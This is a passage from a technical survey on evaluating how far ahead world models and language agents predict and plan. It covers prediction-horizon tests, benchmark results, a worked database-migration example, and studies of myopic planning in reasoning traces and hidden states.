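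| Replace the model with an untrained one | If success stays high, the learned predictions add nothing | 0.8%, against 76% with trained models |

For the third control, the model predicts the outcomes of a recorded action sequence and fifteen random ones, and the tester checks which prediction is closest to the real outcome. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. With a rollout of only five steps, accuracy at a distance of twenty steps fell to 34%, so the rollout in this test must also cover the full distance. The untrained model in the last row had the same planner and expert subgoals as the trained ones, so its result rules out the possibility that the subgoals alone solved the tasks.

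The simulator control is the most informative of the four, but it requires an environment that the tester can save and restore exactly. The second and third controls require only recorded runs.

### Accurate models that planned badly

If a larger predictor can improve its predictions without planning further, prediction error may be a poor way to choose between models. Singh (2026) reports a more extreme case in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small latent world model. Singh tested three trained models on TwoRoom, in which a dot has to move around two rooms joined by a door. The table gives each model's one-step error as a fraction of the error from predicting that nothing moves, and the share of 50 goals it reached.

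| Model | One-step error | Goals 25 frames ahead | Goals 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goals 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

More accurate models did better when the goal was near, but the least accurate model was by far the best when the goal was distant. With 50 steps allowed, the two accurate models overshot so badly that, on average, they finished further from the goal than a dot that moved at random. The difference between those two models is small enough to be due to chance.

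One possible explanation is how far ahead the planner simulated. Its rollout covered five blocks of five frames, so a goal 25 frames ahead was at the end of the rollout and a goal 100 frames ahead was far beyond it. In the robot study, even a perfect simulator failed when the goal was beyond the rollout. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the planner choose extreme actions that carry the dot past its goal, but did not test this.

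Three models, each from a single training run, are very little evidence. The least accurate one also received one frame of history while the others received three, which could have caused the difference. The distant goals were also unusual, because they came from episodes in which the program that generated the training data had almost always failed to reach its own target. The results show that choosing a model by its one-step error can go wrong, but they don't establish that accuracy itself harms long-range planning.

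Singh also found that how the goal is defined can matter more than the model. The released LeWorldModel reached 84% of goals set 25 frames ahead. On the same fifty episodes, it reached 8% when the goal was each episode's recorded final target, even with three times as many steps.

### When imagining further ahead makes things worse

Longer rollouts don't always help. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a world model for simulated control tasks and reports how trained models scored when only their planning length changed. Spinning an object with a finger and reaching for a point went best at the normal length of six steps, while balancing a pole went best at 12 and running at 14. At 20 steps, balancing still scored 5% above its six-step result, but running scored 9% below, reaching 16% below and finger-spinning 86% below.

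Unlike the planner in the robot study, the one in *HaM-World* adds the rewards it expects during the rollout to an estimate of the rewards that would follow. Extending the rollout therefore helps less than it would without that estimate, but still adds prediction errors. This fits the earlier result that a shorter planning horizon can work better when the model is inaccurate.

Prediction errors may not be the whole explanation, though. At 20 steps, the model's error was largest on the reaching task, where performance fell only 16%, and smaller on finger-spinning, where performance fell 86%. The planner also tried the same number of action sequences at every length, even though good 20-step sequences are harder to find than good six-step ones. A tester who sees performance fall with planning length should repeat the test with more samples before attributing the drop to prediction errors.

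A second ranking test in the paper doesn't need an expert. From each of 600 starting states, *HaM-World* and an established world model called TD-MPC2 scored the same 64 action sequences, and the simulator then showed how good each sequence actually was. *HaM-World* picked the best sequence in 33% of cases and TD-MPC2 in 15%, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Average regret, the reward lost by following the model's choice instead of the best one, was 0.33 for *HaM-World* and 0.67 for TD-MPC2.

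If no score is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, regret is at most $2\epsilon$, because the best sequence can look at most $\epsilon$ worse than it is and the chosen one at most $\epsilon$ better. Regret is a fairer way to compare models than errors in latent states, because each model has its own latent states, and an error of 2 may be large in one model but trivial in another.

### Choices for another evaluator

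A ranking test is easier when the alternatives are random. With random alternatives and with targets and rollouts of 20 steps, all five encoders in the robot study had average expert percentiles below 0.4. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the random alternatives with slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, the averages rose to between 13 and 35. None of the encoders met the threshold, and DINOv2, the best encoder in the five-step test, came fourth. An encoder's measured range can therefore be at least 20 steps against random actions but less than 20 against realistic ones.

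Alternatives can also be too similar to the expert's actions. A slightly altered sequence may work just as well, and the test would then count a harmless preference as a mistake. Where a simulator is available, regret avoids this problem. Without one, the most useful alternatives are those the agent would consider. In one of Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments, a trained robot policy proposed eight sequences at each step and the world model chose among them, which raised success from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the same method raised success from 2.5% to 6%.

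The spacing of the tested distances limits how precise the range can be. The robot study tested ten steps and then twenty, so a range of "ten" could mean anything from 10 to 19. For V-JEPA 2.1, a straight line between the two measurements crosses the threshold at about 12 steps. The difference between encoders with ranges of five and ten could be equally uncertain. Testing widely spaced distances first, then several more around the point where the curve crosses the threshold, would give a more precise range with few extra tests.

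The threshold is partly arbitrary. If it had been 5, V-JEPA 2.1's range would have been five steps, because its percentile at ten steps was just above 5. If it had been 20, DINOv2's range would have been at least twenty steps. A percentile of 10 means that ten random sequences looked better than the expert's, and a planner that takes the best-looking sequence would choose one of those. Whether this does harm depends on how good those sequences are, so the tester should check the threshold against task results. An average of 10 can also hide serious failures, because the model could rank the expert's sequence first in four fifths of situations and do no better than chance in the rest.

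Some ranges reach the largest distance tested, so they are only lower bounds. This happened on six of the sixteen tasks even with five-step rollouts. An average that counts these ranges as exactly 20 steps will be too low. Testing further is often impossible because the demonstrations end. As the target distance grows, short demonstrations and late starting points drop out. The robot study had 394 usable starting points for targets up to five steps away but only 212 for targets twenty steps away. A curve can therefore rise or fall because the set of starting points changed. Testers can prevent this by using only starting points that allow every distance.

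## Testing language agents in software and text environments

The most informative control in the robot study was an exact copy of the environment, and such copies are easy to make in software. A tester can save a database or a whole virtual computer, run a command, record what happens and restore the saved copy. The tester can then check a language agent's predictions directly against what its commands do.

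### Freeze, predict, execute, compare

A consequence-prediction test has five steps:

1. Run an agent on realistic tasks and save the environment at several points, including its files, databases, running programs and clock.
2. For each saved point, choose a sequence of actions, such as the next four commands that the agent went on to run.
3. Show the model only what the agent could see at that point. Ask it for the state after the first action, after the second, and so on.
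4. Run the actions on the saved copy and record the real state after each one.
5. Score the prediction at each depth, then restore the copy.

The sequences should include commands that fail, because otherwise a model could score well by always predicting success. The tester should also run each sequence more than once to find results that vary, because no prediction can match every run if a website returns different search results each time. Emails, payments and other actions that reach outside the copied environment need a stand-in that records the request without sending it.

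In a second version of the test, the tester gives the model a goal and asks for its next several actions, without showing it the result of each one. This is closer to what agents do, but it measures choice as well as prediction. A model can know what each command does and still choose a poor one, or it can reproduce a familiar series of commands without predicting anything. Asking the model to predict states is therefore the better way to measure its prediction horizon.

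### What to ask for and how to score it

The model can predict the full state, only the changes, or a few facts that matter to the decision. Predicting the full state is awkward for web pages because, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes, a page can run to thousands of tokens while a typical action changes only a handful of elements. If an action changes 5 elements out of 2,000, a prediction that nothing changes is correct for 99.75% of them. Testers should therefore compare every full-state score with the score of this no-change prediction.

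Asking only for the changes avoids the problem, but the format can affect the measured horizon. The survey cites work on web agents in which short descriptions of changes were about as useful as full pages for choosing between actions when the agent planned only a short way ahead, but lost their value fastest as it planned further ahead.

Decision facts are the easiest to score because a program can check whether a table exists, how many rows it has or whether the tests pass. The tester has to choose these facts before seeing any predictions, and may leave out one that turns out to matter.

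Exact matching is too strict for free text, so a language model can act as judge and accept paraphrases. But the judge can be too lenient and miss the one detail that matters. The survey gives the example of a predicted shop page that looks almost identical to the real one but lacks the product the agent wants. A loosely worded prediction that includes the product would lead to the right click. One method, BehR, therefore has a fixed reference agent read both the predicted and the real page, and compares how likely the agent is to take the recorded next action after each. Like the action-ranking test, this measures whether errors change decisions, but it misses any error that the reference agent ignores.

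A test without tools measures the model's own predictions. If the model has tools, it might instead run the commands in a scratch copy of the environment and read off the answer, so its prediction horizon could extend for as long as the copy behaves like the original. Both results are useful, but evaluators should report them separately.

Testers can undo every action by restoring a saved copy of the environment, but an agent doing real work can't. Testers should mark which actions the agent could reverse in real work and report prediction accuracy separately for those it couldn't. In a test with 95 file edits and 5 permanent deletions, accuracy on the deletions would barely affect the overall average.

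### A database migration in four commands

Suppose a shop has 1,000 orders in a database table called `orders`, and an agent has to add a currency to each one. It plans four commands:

1. Create an empty table, `orders_new`, with an extra column for the currency.
2. Copy the orders into `orders_new`, looking up each currency in the customer's record.
3. Delete `orders`.
4. Rename `orders_new` to `orders`.

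Earlier output shows that 12 orders belong to customers whose records no longer exist. The copy command copies only orders with a matching customer, so it skips those 12 without an error message. The tester asks two models which tables will exist after each command and how many rows each table will have.

| After command | Real state | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `orders` 1,000, `orders_new` 0 | Right | Right |
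| 2 | `orders` 1,000, `orders_new` 988 | Wrong: `orders_new` 1,000 | Right |
| 3 | `orders_new` 988 only | Wrong: `orders_new` 1,000 | Wrong: `orders` still exists |
| 4 | `orders` 988 only | Wrong: `orders` 1,000 | Right |

Model A's later errors may all come from one mistake. To check, the tester can give it the true state after the second command and ask about the remaining two. If it now answers correctly, the first mistake caused the later errors. That mistake is still serious, because the third command permanently deletes the 12 missing orders.

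Model B predicts the final state correctly, so it would get full marks on a test of the final state alone. But it fails to predict that no table called `orders` exists between the third and fourth commands, when the shop's website can't find any orders. A model that predicted this gap could run both commands as a single transaction, in databases that support this, so that other programs never see the state in between. The prediction horizon in this example is one command for Model A and two for Model B.

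With many migrations, the tester can draw two curves. The table shows invented results for one model on 100 migrations.

| Commands ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state right | 96 | 84 | 78 | 86 |
| This state and all earlier ones right | 96 | 82 | 71 | 66 |

At an 80% threshold, the prediction horizon is two commands on either curve, even though the model gets 86% of final states right. In 20 of those 86 cases, it gets an earlier state wrong. The second row applies to plans in which every step has to go as expected.

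Asking a model for every intermediate state can improve its final answer, because the model then writes out its working, which greatly helped models in the earlier state-tracking experiments. The tester should therefore also ask for only the final state in separate runs.

### What one-step accuracy hides

According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the Word2World study trained language models to predict the next state in five text environments and reached about 99% one-step accuracy in structured ones, such as ALFWorld, a game of household chores. By the earlier calculation, that would put the 50% horizon at 68 steps.

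That calculation is too optimistic if the errors cluster where the agent learns something new. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the world model's predictions on ALFWorld were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the outcome followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the outcome revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. Average accuracy therefore depends on how often the agent opens something, and a rollout that depends on what is in the first cabinet may be no better than a guess.

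Testers should report outcomes that follow from visible facts separately from outcomes that depend on hidden facts. Better modelling can help an agent predict the first kind further ahead, but for the second kind, the agent may do better to look for the hidden facts before it commits to a plan.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much the predictions helped. At each step, the agent proposed four actions, the world model predicted the next observation for each, and a second model estimated the chance of eventual success from there. The agent solved 66.4% of 274 games when it chose the action with the highest estimate, compared with 56.9% when it used a majority vote among the four proposals. It solved 70.4% with the real next observations instead of predictions, but only 59.1% when newly revealed objects were removed from those observations. The world model only had to predict one step ahead,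 because the second model estimated the chance of success after that step.

The survey cites work by Mei and colleagues on longer predictions, in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time but rarely scored above 65% on matching a full procedure. Because these are different tasks, the gap doesn't measure how accuracy falls as predictions get longer. The same researchers built R-WoM, which looks up tutorials before simulating several steps at once. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, its rollouts were useful for up to three steps, and performance declined beyond that. This three-step limit is close to a prediction horizon, although it may also reflect how the agent used the rollouts.

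### Choosing one, two or three actions in advance

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the second version of the test. Each case gives the model a goal, a set of tools and the record of a partly completed run, including the tools' output so far. The model then writes the next one, two or three actions without seeing any new output. There are 300 cases for each number of actions. Another language model checks the answer, using a recorded solution as a reference, and fails it for any error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 12 models.

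| Model | One action | Two actions | Three actions | One-action rate cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 77.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3 | 83.7 | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Correctness fell with each added action for all 12 models. The last column shows the expected rate for three actions if each had the same independent chance of being right. Every model's actual rate was within six points of the expected one, so the results look like the constant-risk curve. But three actions are too few to rule out other curves, because a mix of easy and hard cases could hide a growing risk of error.

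At a threshold of 80%, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could plan two actions ahead, GPT-5 one and GPT-4o none. With 300 cases, the margin of error is four or five percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5 and Claude may be due to chance. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4o could plan two actions ahead, and the other three models passed at every length tested.

The types of error suggest that missing tool output was part of the problem. Logic errors, which include relying on results that the model doesn't have yet, rose from 9% of GPT-5's one-action answers to 23% of its three-action answers, and from 18% to 44% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never invented tools or data when it wrote one action, but did so in 4% of its three-action answers.

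Some of the decline may have causes other than poor foresight. If the first call returns a booking number that the second call needs, no model can know that number beforehand, yet the scoring rules treat vague parameters as errors. Longer answers also give the judge more chances to find fault.

A separate part of the benchmark shows that longer plans can score higher than short ones when the rules are looser. On the same cases as the one-action test, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan for the whole task 80% of the time, compared with 67% for three actions. For whole plans, Sun and colleagues rewrote the request to include information that would otherwise have emerged during the run. They also checked only whether the plan used each tool for the right purpose and with the right type of data.

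The main benchmark never runs the proposed actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote simulated tool output for many of the tasks, so a correct answer may fit a plausible course of events but not what would really happen. In a separate check, Sun and colleagues did run plans on τ²-bench, where agents help simulated customers, and the results show that judging a plan correct is no substitute for running it. After one round of feedback, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, but the average reward from carrying them out rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

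### Checking every action against formal rules

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses a program instead of a judge to check plans. It defines each task in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before an action and what the action changes. The model sees only a description in ordinary language. In one group of tasks, a server must have spare capacity before it can take on more work. A plan that overloads a server and then moves the work elsewhere fails, even if the final arrangement would be acceptable.

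The study ran four models on 50 tasks with nine methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Six of the methods made the model write a complete plan in advance. The other three were agent designs that acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any point, but their first illegal action ended the run. Every model did worse when it acted step by step. The best combination of model and planning method solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while no agent solved more than 40%.

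Acting should not have been harder, because an agent could have read the full description, written the same plan and carried it out. It also had enough turns to inspect the state before every step of the shortest solution. But the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and illegal actions ended most of the failed runs. In the earlier debugging examples, agents received each test result automatically and could try again after a mistake. These agents had to ask for feedback and could not recover from an illegal action, so such an error was more like deleting a database table than attempting a bug fix that fails.

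Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems identified them as unsolvable in fewer than 10% of runs. Showing that a task can't be done requires ruling out every possible route, so these tasks are a demanding test of lookahead.

The rules in these tasks are complete and predictable, unlike those in most offices. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old by current standards, so the success rates may be a poor guide to how the newest systems would perform. The method could also measure a prediction horizon, because the program can calculate the exact state after each legal action. A tester could ask the model for that state at every depth and score the answers without a judge.

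### Agents with a simulator

An agent can use a tool to make predictions instead of making them itself. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* gave nine models that accept images and text access to a simulator. The models had to cross a frozen lake, navigate rooms, handle objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. At each turn, the agent could act or try an action in the simulator, an exact copy of the environment. The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator.

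The researchers compared agents that could choose to use the simulator with agents that didn't know about it. On the interactive tasks, they also tested agents that were told to simulate before acting. Some agents with optional access used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused its predictions about 15% of the time, and performance fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or required. On the interactive tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with access than without it. Llama models used the simulator most but gained little.

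Without the simulator, GPT-5 succeeded in 47% of attempts on average and in only 6% on Sokoban, so it had plenty of room to improve. The simulator was exact on the interactive tasks, so simulation errors can't explain the poor results there. The researchers found that agents often simulated a single future without comparing alternatives, or trusted their own reasoning over the simulator's results.

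The experiment's design may account for part of the loss, because each simulation used one of the agent's limited turns and left fewer for real actions. A fairer test would limit simulations separately from real actions, then measure how often the agent used simulations and how its success changed.

An agent carrying out the shop's migration could face the same choice if it had a copy of the database. It could run all four commands on the copy and count 988 orders before changing the real table. If it skips this test, or sees the count and continues anyway, it will still delete the other 12 orders from the real table.

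## Checking whether an agent acts on its own lookahead

An agent that sees the count of 988 orders and deletes the original table anyway has predicted correctly but not used the prediction. Measuring its prediction horizon would not reveal this problem. A tester also needs to know how many steps ahead the agent considers before it chooses, and how many of those steps affect the choice. Researchers call both "planning depth".

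Suppose an agent writes out six steps, predicts the first four correctly and bases its choice on the first alone. Its prediction horizon is four steps, but it acts as if it could see only one step ahead. Another agent might write the same six steps and base its choice on all of them, including the two wrong ones, and a reader couldn't tell the two agents apart from their written plans alone.

### Search trees in written reasoning

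Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a board game, this reasoning often names possible moves and the opponent's replies, so a tester can compare what a model considered with what it played. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board and the first to line up four pieces wins. The game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

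In the study's tournament, every pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The companies behind proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the rest of the analysis covers the 14 models with readable reasoning, which produced 9,696 traces.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. Moves the model considered are at depth 1, the opponent's replies are at depth 2, the model's answers to those replies are at depth 3, and so on. GPT-5 could include only moves stated explicitly in the trace. A person checked its work by building trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 missed more nodes at greater depths, but it also added about as many wrong ones, so it did not make the trees systematically shallower.

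The maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Individual models averaged between 1.00 and 3.48. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. After accounting for this, Chen and colleagues found no effect of depth on the win rate. They could have missed a moderate effect, because they had only 14 models and those that looked further ahead also tended to consider more moves.

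### Four ways to turn a tree into a move

To find out how much of the tree affected the choice, the study compared four rules for predicting each model's move. They all use the same kind of scoring function, $h(s)$, which rates a board position $s$ by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row, and by how close the pieces are to the centre. The rules differ in which positions they score:

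- The *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move for themselves.
- The *myopic* rule scores only the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree.
- The *discount* rule mixes the two.
- The *no-tree* rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

The discount rule gives a position the value

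$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the tree ends at } s \\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model moves next} \\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ stands for the positions that follow $s$ in the tree. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later positions count. At 1 the formula becomes the full-tree rule, and at 0 it becomes the myopic rule.

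In this invented tree, the model considers two moves and two replies to each.

| Candidate move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 and −6 | −6 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 |

The myopic rule picks A because 5 is greater than 3. The full-tree rule picks B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −6. Under the discount rule, A is worth $5 - 11\gamma$ and B is worth $3 - 2\gamma$, so the choice switches from A to B when $\gamma$ rises above 2/9, or about 0.22.

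Under each rule, the probability of a move is proportional to $e^{V}$. For this tree, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it about 0.1%. If the model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule. Chen and colleagues fitted the scoring weights separately for each rule and each language model, then compared how well the rules predicted all the moves.

The myopic rule predicted choices better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. Every rule that used the trees still did better than the no-tree rule, so knowing which moves a model considered helped predict its choice, even though knowing what it wrote about later moves did not.

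Two checks support the comparison. The researchers simulated players that followed each rule, and the fitting procedure identified the right rule in both cases for 12 of the 13 models. The exception had the least data. They also repeated the analysis with a more general scoring function, in case the original one suited shallow positions. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule. But $\gamma$ rose above zero for three models, to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so later positions may have had some influence on their choices. With $\gamma$ at 0.44, the discount rule would pick B in the example.

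"Myopic" also needs some qualification, because a player can avoid an immediate loss by recognizing a pattern, without searching. If the opponent has three in a row with an open end right after the model's move, the model will lose on the next turn, and the scoring function counts such patterns. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

The full-tree rule also assumes that a model uses its tree in one particular way. The fit alone can't rule out that the model may use its deeper lines differently, for example by rejecting any move that leads to a position it rates as bad for reasons $h$ doesn't capture.

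### Removing parts of the reasoning

A more direct test is to delete part of the reasoning and see whether the move changes. Chen and colleagues did this with three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of the reasoning with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it simulated. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the model being tested the edited text as its own reasoning, and had it choose a move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs containing the final decision so that the model couldn't simply repeat it.

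The table shows how often the move changed for each of the three models.

| Edit | Applied to the chosen move | Applied to the most discussed rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Then restore the paragraphs that simulate only depth 1 | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Then also restore the paragraphs that simulate only depth 2 | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

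Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led to a different move, so the written reasoning clearly affects the choice. But the depth-1 paragraphs were enough to bring back the original move almost every time, even without any deeper analysis of that move.

This is good evidence that the models did not need the text of the deeper lines to make the final choice, but weaker evidence that those lines never affected it. A paragraph that mentions only the candidate move can also contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", which the model may have reached by working through the replies. Restoring the paragraph would then restore the conclusion of that search. A tester could avoid this problem by changing a deep outcome from a win to a loss, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue its reasoning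 from there.

A model that predicts later positions poorly may do better if it ignores deep lines, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why the models they studied ignored them. Others are that the models' attention mechanism can't carry values back through a long text, or that the models learned to judge moves by obvious threats. The study measured how far ahead the models looked and what affected their choices, but not whether the replies they predicted were realistic, so it can't show whether using the deeper lines would have led to better moves.

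### Inferring human planning depth from moves

Chen and colleagues compare the models' 1.78 plies with a depth of four to six plies for people playing the same game. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can observe a person's search tree directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred planning depth from the moves people played.

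They used a computer model of a human player, described in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*. The model scores positions by simple features, as in the later study of language models. It builds a tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and it drops moves with low scores. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes overlooks a feature. Another setting controls how long the search continues. The researchers adjusted these settings until the model's choices matched a player's as closely as possible, then used the fitted model's search depth as an estimate of how deeply the player searched. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the average fitted setting corresponds to extending the tree 636 times, to a depth of about five plies.

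The main finding was that people plan more deeply as they gain expertise. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place this in an old debate about whether experts mostly search further ahead or mostly recognize better patterns. Fitting the computer model's feature weights and search length together is meant to separate the two. But if the model leaves out a pattern that experts recognize, its estimate of search depth could rise because of better recognition rather than deeper search. A separate experiment eases this concern somewhat, because the estimated depth also varied with the time players had for each move.

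The two depths are not directly comparable, because the human estimate includes moves that players never put into words, while the language-model figure includes only moves that the models wrote down. People asked to think aloud might also produce shallow trees. The comparison of rules is more informative. The full-tree rule predicted human moves better than the myopic rule did, whereas the myopic rule was the better predictor for every language model.

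*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* infers depth from behaviour more simply. People collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. The researchers simulated eight planners, one for each depth, and checked which best predicted the gems that people collected before they first turned back. At every required depth, the planner that looked exactly that far ahead predicted best. This suggests that people adjust their planning depth to the required lookahead, so a single average may be a poor guide to what a person could do on a harder problem.

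### When the choice depends only on the next step

An agent can also ignore the future because of how it selects actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. They argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning works roughly like this, with the score reflecting how plausible each next step looks.

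They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose it scores action *a* above action *b*. They construct an environment in which neither action brings an immediate reward, but *a* leads to a dead end and *b* leads to a state where the next step earns a reward $M$. The agent takes *a* and earns nothing, and its loss has no upper limit because $M$ can be any size.

*Beam search* doesn't fix this, even though it keeps the $B$ partial plans with the highest total scores. An environment can have $B + 1$ worthless first actions that all score higher than the good one, so the search drops the good plan before reaching the reward. An agent that simulates one step beyond each action and counts the reward there would find $M$ in both environments.

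Looking further ahead also has a limit. If the agent adds up the rewards of the next $k$ steps in a task of $H$ steps, there are environments in which its loss compared with the best plan is at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With $H = 50$ and $k = 3$, the agent can miss 12 times the largest reward, because each reward comes just after the point where its lookahead ends.

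These are worst cases, and they depend on the score leaving out an action's later consequences. If the scores already reflect long-term results, an agent can choose the highest-scoring action and still do well. For example, a chess player who has learned that a certain capture loses the game can avoid it without searching ahead. The proofs therefore show what can go wrong with this way of choosing, but not how often it goes wrong in language models.

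Wang and colleagues studied that question using tasks in which an agent answers questions by following links between facts in a database. They built traps into the first step, which were actions that scored high immediately but led away from the answer. Agents that scored one step at a time took the trap 56% of the time, compared with 72% for agents with beam search and 24% for agents with a short lookahead. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap.

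Their remedy, FLARE, takes the final choice away from the model's step-by-step reasoning. Before each action, it simulates many possible continuations, by default three steps long. A language model compares the resulting sequences and scores them, and the program passes each sequence's score back to every action that led to it. To decide which action to simulate next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

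$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ combines the scores of the simulated sequences that took action $a$ in state $s$. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the action was tried there, and $c$ sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried. When the simulations end, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, observes the result and plans again. This procedure bases the choice on the simulated outcomes, so the agent can't write them down and then ignore them.

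FLARE reduced the rate of falling into traps to 18%. On the hardest set of questions, it raised average accuracy from 60% to 72% across eight combinations of language model and agent design. On ALFWorld, the game of household chores, it raised an agent's success rate from 61% to 78%. A version that simulated continuations but then committed to a whole sequence reached 74%.

In the question-answering tests, however, the agents could follow the real links, so the simulations contained no prediction errors. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also reached 77% on ALFWorld with only partial lookahead, close to FLARE's score. Training can apparently build enough foresight into an agent's scores to make up for much of the missing search, at least on that game.

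### Looking for plans inside the model

Written reasoning may leave out some of what a model computes, so researchers look for unwritten plans in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers, such as the model's eventual answer.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on two models across 12 kinds of task. In the clearest test, the model counted through a list in writing to determine whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks, the probe predicted the final answer correctly 51% of the time with one digit left to count, no better than guessing, and 97% of the time after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, the probe's accuracy was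 51% and 94%.

The prompt contained the whole list, so the model could in principle have computed the answer from the start. But it did not need the answer to write the next line of its count, so a model that plans only as far as its next sentence requires would give the same result.

Other results show how a probe can appear to find a plan. On the counting task, the probe could predict the length of the model's reasoning from the first few words, but only because the reasoning grows with the length of the list. It predicted poorly on a task where the length of the reasoning depended on a path the model had yet to trace. For questions about everyday knowledge, the probe could often guess the final answer almost immediately. On almost all the tasks, though, these early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal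 is a rough impression of the answer, and that the model has not worked out the steps in advance.

A different method gives more evidence of planning in some tasks. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed a model's internal activity into a small set of codes. They then measured how much the code for the prompt, $A$, reveals about the code for a later output, $B$, using the mutual information

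$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure is zero when the two codes are unrelated and grows as knowing one narrows down the other. In sentences from an artificial grammar, its value ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its value for the next token. When the model had to find a path through a network from a start to a goal, the value stayed high for later points. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal.

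The models also kept information about correct paths that they did not go on to write. On short paths, the prompt's code carried six to eight times as much information about the other correct path as about a decoy, and on longer paths 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. The researchers had trained these small models specifically on such tasks, so the results show that this kind of model can plan several tokens ahead when its task rewards planning, but not that large general-purpose models usually do.

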